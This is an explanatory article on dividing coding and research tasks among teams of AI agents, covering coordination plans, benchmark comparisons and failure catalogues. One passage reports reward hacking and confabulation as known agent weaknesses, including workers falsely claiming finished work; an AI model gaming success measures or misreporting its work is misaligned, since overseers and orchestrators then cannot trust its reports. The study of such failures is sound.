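# Dividing a task among AI agents: boundaries, verification and responsibility for errors

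## What does a team of AI agents need that a single agent does not?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a command that runs a program, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the tool calls, passes messages and stores the files. At each step the model works only from the text in its context, which consists of its instructions and what it has read and written since.

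A multi-agent system runs several agents on one task, each with its own context. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* recommends this when the material would take up too much of a single context, when parts of the task can proceed at the same time, or when different parts call for different tools. Such teams can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that together reproduced a formal (computer-checkable) proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

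### One program, written twice

Suppose someone asks for a contact-list program that stores names with phone numbers, finds a person by name and prints the whole list. A single agent might start with the storage code. It decides to store phone numbers as text, so that leading zeros are kept, and to allow two people to have the same name. Nobody specified these choices, but the agent follows them when it writes the search function because they are still in its context or in a file it wrote a few minutes earlier.

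Now three agents write the same program. One, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the other two, the workers. One worker writes the storage and the other writes the search and the printing, each editing its own copy of the files. The orchestrator then merges their changes into one version.

The second worker has to call the storage code before that code exists, so it guesses that a lookup will return one record for each name. The first worker has allowed for two people called Kim, so its lookup returns a list. Each change is reasonable on its own and they merge without any warning, but the program breaks the first time somebody searches. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests of paired coding agents with almost the same fault, in which one agent's lookup function returns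 a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary (a table that pairs keys with values).

### What the single agent had without asking

A team of agents needs somebody to decide beforehand who does what and what information they pass to each other, because each worker has only the information in its instructions and what it can look up. A single agent has nobody to inform and keeps one memory of every decision, though that memory is limited. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate store because the harness cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Early lead agents in Anthropic's system gave workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains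 of 2025. Anthropic now holds that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

A single agent works on one copy of the files, so whatever it writes immediately becomes the current state of the project. Agents on a team can overwrite each other's work if they share a copy, and they end up with different versions if they work on separate ones. Either way, the team needs a rule about who may change what and someone to combine the parts. Mediratta and colleagues found runs in which two agents had agreed by message on a correct joint design and then failed because each left the merging to the other.

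A team also needs a plan that sets when each part is due and who acts if it does not arrive. A lone agent finishes the storage, goes on to the search and tests at the end, but parallel workers have no such sequence unless someone imposes it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that lacked such a plan. The coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. Its orchestrator began sensibly by examining the original program and writing the code that all the commands would share. After 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 workers, which all started within 11 seconds, each with its own source files and a description of the shared interface (the point where one part of the work uses another). It then waited for the whole batch, assuming the workers had two hours. Two of them reported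 back by minute 27. The deadline cut off the other 18, one of which had not written its command at all, and the orchestrator never reached the assembly and final tests it had planned. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Finally, when a single agent wrote the whole program, any error was in that agent's own work. With three agents, the error may be in the storage, the search, the orchestrator's instructions, or the fit between two parts that are each correct alone. The team therefore has to agree in advance on an acceptance test that each part must pass to count as done. It also needs a test of the combined program to check that the parts work together.

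For the contact list, a plan that answers all of this could be quite short:

| To settle before the start | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who does what | Worker 1 writes storage; worker 2 writes search and printing |
| What passes between the parts | A lookup takes a name and returns a list of records, empty if nobody matches; phone numbers are text |
| Who may change what | Each worker edits only its own files; only the orchestrator edits the definition of a record |
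| When each part is due | Both parts by minute 20 of 30 |
| What counts as done | Storage returns both people called Kim; search prints both, and prints a message when it finds nobody |
| Who combines the parts | The orchestrator, which then runs a search on the combined program |
| Who acts if one fails | At minute 20 the orchestrator writes any missing part itself |

Mediratta and colleagues describe a coordination strategy with four items: when each agent acts, what it can see of the other's work, whether the two can exchange messages, and how their changes are combined into one version. Their list can be shorter because the agents in their experiments are given the tasks and the tests. The table above does not include what agents can see or whether they can exchange messages, but both determine how much detail the plan needs. An agent that can neither look at another agent's code nor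 ask about it must get all the information it needs from its instructions.

### Who gives the answers

In the orchestrator-worker arrangement described so far, one agent sees the whole request and can fill in the entire table. The workers don't need to know about each other. But the system depends on that one agent. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent waits for each group of workers to finish and cannot redirect them while they work, so one slow search can hold up everything.

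A team of peers has a common goal and nobody in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with such teams. A Chinese-language account of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), describes one in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to a shared forum. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's finds, while a separate agent ruled on which flaws were new and real. The lack of a plan does little harm in this task, because two agents reading different files need little from each other, but it matters more when agents write connected code. Anthropic observes more generally that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, and struggle when they are long-lived peers with their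 own goals and no clear hierarchy.

In the third arrangement, the agents have no common goal. They work in one shared place, each for a different principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Mediratta and colleagues give the example of two developers and one line of code that sorts a list. The first developer wants the sorting to ignore capital letters, and the second wants an option for descending order. Each agent rewrites the line correctly for its own developer, but the two versions conflict. An agent that knew of both requests could write a line that satisfies both, but neither agent received both. A single orchestrator for everyone would have to collect the requests of thousands of people, which Mediratta and colleagues reject as a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

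Where no agent has the authority to fill in the table, the rules of the place they share can fill in some of it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose agents shared such things as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The groups did worse than a single agent serving everyone. For the budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved results. For the food order, blocking every agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped. The harness can enforce this timing rule whatever the agents intend.

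### Dividing in advance or along the way

Plans also differ in when they are made. In static concurrency, as Li and colleagues call it, developers decide before any task arrives how many agents there will be, what roles they will have and where they will wait for each other. In dynamic concurrency, the main agent decides during the work whether to start workers, when, and for what. Current coding agents do this in different ways. Claude Code writes a script that lays out parallel stages and their dependencies. Kimi Code starts a batch of workers from one template and waits for their reports. In Codex, workers can start their own workers, and the main agent keeps working while exchanging messages with them.

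Fixing the division in advance requires someone to foresee how to split the task, which may be impossible for a large, unfamiliar program. Its advantage is that people can examine the plan once and correct it before the next run. An agent that divides the task as it works can use what it has discovered, as the seqtk orchestrator did when it studied the original tool before dividing up its commands. But the model then writes the plan mid-task and under time pressure, which is how the mistaken two-hour limit entered the seqtk plan.

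### Older answers to the same problem

Most of this was familiar before language models. The programmer Melvin Conway wrote in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that "once scopes of activity are defined, a coordination problem is created". He reasoned that if two parts of a system connect, the people who designed them must have agreed on an interface. Organisations therefore produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a principle known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, a firm assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

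Conway also noted that the number of possible lines of communication is roughly half the square of the number of people. The exact number for *n* members is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so three agents have 3 lines, twenty have 190 and a thousand have almost half a million. A large team cannot use them all, so it has to reduce what its members need to tell each other.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas treated a module, a part of a program, as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", and compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. The obvious way follows the steps of the work: read the lines, rearrange them, sort them, print them. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so the teams must design the tables together, and a later change to how the text is stored affects every module. In the other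 division, only one module depends on how the text is stored, and the others call its functions to get a particular character of a particular word. The teams then mainly need to agree on the names of functions and the number and types of their inputs.

Parnas advised listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hiding each one inside a single module. In the contact list, only the storage worker needs to know whether the records are in a text file or a database. *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999), an article from Bell Labs, concluded from Conway and Parnas that technical design and the organisation of the work are inseparable. With agents the connection is very direct, because a hidden decision is text that the other workers never need in their contexts.

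Work passed between agents can still go wrong at the boundary. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, proposed writing down what each side must do, using the example of a courier in Paris. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the caller's duty is a precondition and the called routine's duty is a postcondition. The caller is at fault if the precondition does not hold, and the routine is at fault if the precondition holds but the postcondition fails. Such a contract restores some of the clear responsibility a single agent has, because it ties a given failure to one side, but it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

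In the Contract Net Protocol, a "contract" is instead the assignment of a task. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of machines with no shared memory. A machine with a task to assign, called the manager, announces it. Idle machines capable of doing the task send bids, and the manager awards it to the most suitable bidder. That machine, the contractor, does the work and reports the result. It may also divide its task and become a manager in turn. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. The protocol determines which machine does each task and which one responds to a failure, but it provides little help in making different contractors' results fit together. Smith considered it best suited to problems that break into relatively independent subtasks.

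### How far agents resemble a human team

Conway and Parnas wrote about people, but their arguments depend only on divided knowledge and limited communication, so they also apply to AI agents. It is less safe to assume that agents share the habits of human teams.

Having to find and pay programmers limits the size of a company's teams somewhat, but an orchestrator can start twenty copies of a model in seconds. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes launched 50 worker agents for a simple question. As copies are added, the lines of communication between them multiply just as they do between people.

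Copies of a model also tend to overlook the same errors. 冷眸 reports from Anthropic's experiments that agents built on the same underlying model vary little in behaviour and make much the same key decisions. Having a second copy review the work helps somewhat, because it starts with a fresh context, but it will probably miss the kinds of error that the model tends to miss. Human reviewers differ more in education and habits, so agreement among three people is stronger evidence that the work is correct than agreement among three copies.

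A team of agents also needs written notes to replace the memory that human colleagues rely on. Programmers who built the contact list on Monday still remember on Tuesday why they stored the phone numbers as text, but an agent starts each run with only what the harness puts into its context. A worker that replaces a failed one has no information about what its predecessor tried unless a record of it exists.

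An orchestrator also cannot rely on a worker's claim that its part is finished. Anthropic lists confabulation (confidently stating invented facts) and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task) among the weaknesses of current agents. A worker that sends no report may still have produced work. Of the 18 seqtk workers that never reported back, five had already put their source files in the shared folder, where the orchestrator could have found them.

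## Does dividing the task help, and what goes wrong when it does not?

The failed seqtk run was one of 2,124 that Li and colleagues ran to test whether parallel workers improve a coding agent's results. They gave the same 354 tasks to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each product did every task twice, once with the option to start workers and once without it. The model, prompt, environment and time limit were the same in both runs, so any difference should come from the workers or from chance.

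The tasks varied greatly in size. A hundred came from SWE-bench Verified and involve repairing existing programs, usually with a few dozen lines of code. RepoZero's 150 tasks involve translating code from Python to JavaScript or from C to Rust, and NL2Repo's 26 involve writing a whole project from a description. In ProgramBench (50 tasks), the source of the seqtk task, the agent rebuilds a command-line program that it can run but whose code it cannot read. LoopsBench (28 tasks) has the longest tasks, each a series of development steps that depend on one another.

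### Results with workers off and on

In this table, the arrows run from the lone agent to the same agent with parallel workers available.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, solved | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero, solved | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo, solved | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
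| LoopsBench, solved | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| All 354 tasks, number solved | 146 → 154 | 164 → 122 | 155 → 136 |
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 → 10.2 | 31.1 → 40.1 | 21.7 → 23.5 |
| Tokens, compared with the lone agent | 3.31 times | 1.41 times | 2.36 times |

Parallel work did better as the programs got larger. Averaged over the three products, the share of tests passed was 8.3 percentage points lower with workers than without on RepoZero, almost the same on NL2Repo, and higher by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. No agent fully solved a ProgramBench task with or without workers, although Codex passed 58.3% of the tests with them and 53.5% without.

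Across all tasks, only Codex solved more with workers than alone, and its gain of eight tasks could be due to chance. Claude Code and Kimi Code solved fewer, and their losses are too large to be explained by chance. The extra tokens also brought little benefit. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with workers, compared with 7.7 million alone.

The results for single benchmarks are less certain, because Li and colleagues mostly ran each task only once per setting, and agents' behavior varies between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved 71 tasks with workers and 71 without, but nine tasks in each group were solved only in that setting. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that workers extend what an agent can do. But two runs in the same setting might differ just as much, and only repeated runs could show whether the workers made the difference.

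Claude Code's threefold improvement on LoopsBench came from solving four more tasks with workers, while still solving the original two. If workers made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The gain is more believable because the average share of LoopsBench tests passed also rose for all three products. Li and colleagues chose their products and models in July 2026, and both change quickly, so the pattern across task sizes may last longer than the exact percentages.

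### Why parallel work was usually slower

Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The contact-list program from the previous section illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a lone agent needs 5 minutes to plan it, 20 to write it and 5 to test it, for a total of 30. Two workers who halved the writing time would cut the total to 20. But if each worker first spends 4 minutes reading the project, the slower one then needs 14 minutes to write its half instead of 10, and the orchestrator takes 10 minutes to merge and test, the total, including planning, is 33 minutes.

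All of these delays appear in the measurements. Workers often did not run in parallel. In the median run, at least two were active at the same time for 52.7% of the run in Claude Code, 23.9% in Codex and 15.6% in Kimi Code. Claude Code and Kimi Code typically started their first worker only after more than a fifth of the run, because the orchestrator was studying the task and preparing assignments. Codex started its first worker much sooner, after 4% of the run, but in about a quarter of its runs the workers never overlapped. Kimi Code also waited for whole batches to finish, as in the seqtk run, which added further delay.

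Dividing the task also created extra work, because workers had to find out things that another agent may already have known. On RepoZero, Claude Code ran 23 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) per task when working alone and 232 with workers. Anthropic also says in its guide that several agents often take longer than one because the total amount of computation grows so much. It recommends parallel agents for thoroughness rather than speed.

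Dividing a task can still save a lot of time. Among the 366 cases that a product solved in both settings, the run with workers was faster in 102 and at least 20% faster in 46. Anthropic's earlier agents searched one query at a time, and letting workers search in parallel and use several tools at once cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. Web searches are well suited to running in parallel because one search rarely has to wait for another and there are no files to merge afterwards.

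### What went wrong in the parallel runs

To find the causes, Li and colleagues read the records of all 1,062 runs with workers available and compared each with the lone agent's run on the same task. Two annotators labelled each run independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 runs.

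| Group of failures | Instances | Most frequent pattern in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging: agents change the same files or environment without coordination | 267 (33.2%) | One agent overwrites a file that is due for delivery (120) |
| Execution governance: the orchestrator manages workers badly after starting them | 233 (29.0%) | A worker stops before its part is finished (128) |
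| Task orchestration: the orchestrator divides the work badly | 229 (28.5%) | So many workers start that time or tokens run out (154) |
| Context management: information is missing or gets lost between agents | 75 (9.3%) | A replacement worker starts again without earlier findings (25) |

The products failed in different ways. Uncoordinated writing made up 62.9% of Codex's instances, which fits a design where the orchestrator keeps editing while its workers do. Claude Code's most typical problem was a badly balanced load, which made up 39.8% of its instances. On the hard LoopsBench tasks, it started an average of 134 workers per task.

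Many of the failures came from the deadline. Starting too many workers and stopping workers early together account for 282 instances, more than a third of the total. A longer time limit would probably prevent some of these failures, but it would use more tokens.

Information failures are surprisingly rare, given that separate contexts distinguish a team from a single agent. Only five instances involved a missing agreement on an interface. The true number may be higher, because annotators can easily see an overwritten file but may miss two incompatible guesses if no test runs them together. The percentages also describe observed coordination failures, not lost tasks, and some runs passed every official test even though one agent had overwritten another's work.

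### When parallel work helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which the version with workers did better than the lone agent. In each pair, it passed more tests, solved a task that the lone agent had not, or finished at least one minute and at least 20% sooner without passing fewer tests. They describe three recurring situations.

In some runs the workers did complementary parts of the job. In one, Kimi Code had to rebuild justext, a text-extraction library. Its orchestrator wrote the central algorithm while eight workers handled delivery files and checks. The run took 468 seconds instead of 734, and both versions passed every test.

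Other runs gained from several attempts at the same problem. Codex's orchestrator and one worker each rebuilt the environment for the game Halite. The orchestrator then combined the worker's map handling with its own message handling, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. The lone agent's version did not build and passed none.

Workers also helped by checking the orchestrator's assumptions. In a set of security exercises on LoopsBench, a Codex worker found a mathematical requirement of one digital-signature scheme while the orchestrator was writing the rest. The orchestrator generalised its algorithm accordingly and passed every check, which the lone agent had not done.

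In each case the orchestrator received something useful in time to use it. Li and colleagues chose these pairs for their good results, so the cases show how workers can help but not how often the same arrangement fails.

### An earlier catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a widely known classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 records of runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and developed categories from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches of records and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's model o1 then applied the labels to 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

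MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. System design problems, including poor specifications, make up 44.2% of the labels. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3%, for instance when an agent goes ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking. The remaining 23.5% are verification problems, such as a missing check or one that accepts a wrong result.

The four most frequent failures are repeating steps (15.7%), acting in a way that does not match one's own reasoning (13.2%), failing to notice that the task is complete (12.4%) and disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%). Together they account for more than half of the labels, and a lone agent can make all of these mistakes. The collection contains no runs by lone agents for comparison, so these shares do not show how much more often agents make such mistakes when a task is divided.

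MAST also has no category for agents that overwrite each other's files, which was the largest problem in the 2026 study. This is probably because the systems differ. The MAST collection includes frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, which give agents fixed roles in a prescribed workflow, while Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can have many workers writing at once. The models in the MAST collection, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much older.

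Cemri and colleagues' more lasting contribution is an experiment on ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. The product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the gains came from how the team was organised.

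### Tasks other than coding, with equal budgets

The comparison of coding products does not show whether the gains came from teamwork or from the additional tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving a lone agent and a team the same prompts, tools and total budget, so each team member could do less. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the agents, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

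They compared a lone agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns work and checks results. In a decentralised team, peers debate until they agree. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and messages between peers. The changes in this table are relative to the lone agent's average score.

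| Benchmark | Lone agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | about +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | about −35%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | about −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
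| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Making items in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The average over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied greatly between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

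Checking also made a difference. Averaged over the six benchmarks, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for a lone agent and 53.7% for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes.

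Their best-known result is that adding agents tends to stop helping once a lone agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from a regression in which the benefit of more agents depends mainly on 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*, where *P* is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. A plausible reason is that a strong lone agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains.

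The exact number is unreliable. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the crossing point could lie some way to either side. The 0.236 no longer has clear statistical support when Kim and colleagues correct either for testing many effects at once or for having only six benchmarks. The finding that tasks on which a lone agent does well are also easier for teams does pass both corrections.

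The threshold fits the later coding results fairly well as a rule of thumb. Excluding ProgramBench, the lone agent solved fewer than 45% of tasks in seven of the 2026 study's combinations of product and benchmark. Workers raised the success rate in five of those seven, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. They raised it in only one of the five combinations where the lone agent solved more than 45%. The tasks with low success rates were often also the largest, so it is unclear from these results whether difficulty or size matters more.

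The coding products in the other study used millions of tokens in total, while Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. With a budget that small, a few messages between agents can leave too few tokens for the work, which may make teams look worse than they would on a long task.

### How many agents are useful?

Kim and colleagues found that a lone agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team 44. Their fitted formula for the number of turns *n* agents take, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, gives about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that if the total budget is fixed, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents.

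The limit on useful team size changes with the model and the measure. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from a centralised team beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that around eight agents is the most efficient size for building web applications, measured by tokens used per agent. Total token use keeps rising as the team grows, and low use per agent does not guarantee a better program. None of these team sizes is a safe default for a different task.

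### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

Developers were arguing about the value of agent teams in June 2025. Yan (2025), writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against them in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He imagined two agents building a copy of Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that matches neither the background nor the original game.

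Yan argued that giving both workers the full request would not be enough, because in practice the request develops over a long conversation and the orchestrator learns things while planning. Even if both workers receive that whole history, neither can see what the other is doing while they work, so their unstated decisions can conflict, as in the contact-list program. He recommended a single agent working step by step, with a second model to condense its history when the context fills up. He expected collaboration between agents to become practical once they communicated better.

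The next day, Anthropic published an account of its research system, reporting that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a lone Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The workers could divide up the companies, while the lone agent searched slowly and never found the answer.

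The comparison did not hold token use equal. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from searching more rather than from dividing the search well. The much smaller gain that Kim and colleagues measured on a related benchmark with equal budgets is consistent with this, though they used different models and a different kind of team.

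The two companies agreed more than the titles of their articles suggested. Anthropic warned that coding usually has fewer independent parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of how Claude Code then used its helpers, which mostly answered questions and did not write code alongside the main agent.

Both have since narrowed their advice. Anthropic now recommends starting with one agent, and mentions teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. It says multiple agents usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task.

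Cognition has moved partly in the other direction. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes arrangements the company now uses, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. A reviewing agent that has not seen the context of Devin, the coding agent, finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. A coding agent can also consult another model on a difficult point. This has worked well between strong models, but less well when the coding agent's own model is weak.

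Devin can now also manage other Devins on larger jobs, which goes beyond the one-writer arrangement. Yan reports that the managers give overly detailed orders about code they do not know well, and write as if the workers had the same information they do. Workers do not pass on discoveries that would help the other agents unless developers make them. He still regards large groups of agents that negotiate freely as mostly a distraction. In his view, the famous demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had the advantage of a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

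The later data support what the two companies agree on. Teams do well when agents can gather information separately, as in the financial tasks, but they tend to do worse than a single agent on short software repairs. A third of the failures in the 2026 study involved shared files, which is a good reason to have one agent do the writing.

The data fit the original Flappy Bird argument less well. Among the failures that annotators could see, overwritten files and workers running out of time were far more common than conflicting assumptions. The gains on NL2Repo and LoopsBench also count against a general rule that only one agent should write, since the workers in those runs could write code too. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared a team with one writer to a team with several, using the same model and budget, so whether a single writer works better, as Cognition still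 maintains, remains an open question.

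## How should a task be split?

Somebody has to decide which part of the task each agent gets, whether the team has one writer or several. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describe early trials in which agents divided coding projects however they liked and missed important parts. In the system Geng and Neubig built next, the orchestrator has to draw a dependency graph before it assigns any work. This graph shows the parts of the task, with an arrow wherever one part needs the result of another.

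### From requirements to owners

Suppose the contact-list program must now also import contacts from a spreadsheet and merge duplicate entries. The orchestrator first lists everything the finished program has to do. It then lists the parts that will do it, each small enough for somebody to verify, and checks that no requirement lacks a part. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, write this check into the instructions for their planning agent. The agent must account for every function and class that the specification names, and must give each module a file, a one-line purpose and a list of the modules it needs. For a library called dictdatabase, its plan had 26 modules. The contact list needs only seven parts:

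| Part | Needs | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a record | Nothing | Orchestrator |
| Storage | Record, duplicate merging | Worker 1 |
| Duplicate merging | Record, storage | Worker 1 |
| Search | Record, storage | Worker 1 |
| Spreadsheet import | Record | Worker 2 |
| Printing | Record | Worker 2 |
| Menu and final assembly | All of the above | Orchestrator |

Storage and duplicate merging depend on each other, because the program checks for duplicates whenever it saves a contact and searches the saved contacts to find them. Geng and Neubig give parts that depend on each other to one worker. Search goes to the same worker because it relies heavily on how storage looks up contacts. Import and printing need only the definition of a record, so another worker can write them at the same time.

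The orchestrator keeps that definition because every part uses it and a change by one worker would affect the other. Geng and Neubig similarly mark some shared files as restricted and tell workers not to change them. The orchestrator is also responsible for the menu, which has to come last, and the tests of the whole program.

The graph determines the order of work as well. In Geng and Neubig's notation, *E* is the set of arrows and *Cₜ* is the set of parts that the team has finished and merged by round *t*. A part *j* is ready when everything it needs is in *Cₜ*:

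Readyₜ(*j*) ⇔ *i* ∈ *Cₜ* for every arrow (*i*, *j*) in *E*

The orchestrator assigns only parts that are ready. Both workers can start once the definition of a record exists. Storage and duplicate merging must be a single part, because if they were separate, each would wait for the other and neither would ever be ready.

UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, adds a test for whether two ready parts can run at the same time. The orchestrator lists what each task will read and write. Two tasks conflict if either one writes something the other reads or writes. Import and printing don't conflict, because both only read the record definition and they write to separate files. According to the slides, tasks in different files can still depend on a shared rule that is changing. For instance, if nobody has decided whether phone numbers include the country code, import and printing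 could treat them differently.

### Parts without an owner

Li and colleagues found 16 cases in which necessary work had no owner. The work was part of the program in 14 cases and the final assembly in the other two. These cases made up only 2% of the coordination failures they counted, but one such gap can ruin an entire run.

In one case, Kimi Code had to build a Python package called verifiers. Its orchestrator divided the work among five workers, who got the parsers and scoring rubrics, the utilities and scripts, the documentation, the example environments, and a mock client for testing, but it assigned nobody the core module that defines the environments. One worker eventually reported that it could not test the package from end to end because the environment classes were missing, and the finished package passed none of the official tests. All five assignments were reasonable, so the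 gap shows up only when somebody compares them with the full list of requirements.

A part that many others depend on also needs to be assigned early. Geng and Neubig compared two runs on minitorch, a small machine-learning library. In one, the orchestrator assigned a worker to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library relies on, and the result passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, several workers were assigned other files but none was assigned `autodiff.py`, and the result passed 8.7%, about half of what a lone agent achieved (17.4%). Two runs cannot show how large the effect usually is. To prevent this mistake, the orchestrator is instructed to favour parts near the start of a dependency chain and parts that allow tests to run sooner.

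### Grouping parts by calculation

For a program with dozens of files, the best grouping may not be obvious. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, treat it as a problem of cutting the dependency graph into groups, one per agent. For a given division *P*, they add up two costs:

*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *α* · *C*(*P*)

*W* is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in sequence, including each agent's queue of files. *C* is the total weight of the arrows between different agents' files, where a heavier arrow means more information to pass on. The factor *α* sets how much communication counts compared with working time. Larger groups of files reduce *C* because more dependencies stay within one agent's work, but they increase *W* because each agent has a longer queue.

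Their system, Co-Coder, works in several steps to look for a division with a low total. A language model reads the specification and outlines which names each file defines and which files it imports. Co-Coder estimates the weight of each arrow from the names that the two files share. It sets aside the utility files that many others use, so that each can be written separately, and gives the top-level files that draw on many others to a single integration group. The Infomap algorithm then groups the remaining files. It models a random walk along the arrows and puts files together if the walk tends to stay among them. Finally, Co-Coder gives a file at the end of a chain its own agent if writing the file takes longer than passing on the necessary context.

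Yang and colleagues tested this on 28 Python projects, with three runs of each. These are the averages for the 18 larger ones:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

The advantage over a lone agent was greater in projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). This is surprising, since teams usually do best when the parts are independent. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the grouping, which keeps closely linked files with one agent, and to the schedule, which starts a file only when the files it needs are finished, so later agents can read the real code instead of guessing. The comparison with one agent per file changes both the grouping and the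 schedule, so it does not show how much each contributes.

The result for Claude Code is weak evidence against its agent teams, because every arrangement ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that Claude Code was not designed for. Any grouping also has a limit. If almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all into one group and a single agent writes the program.

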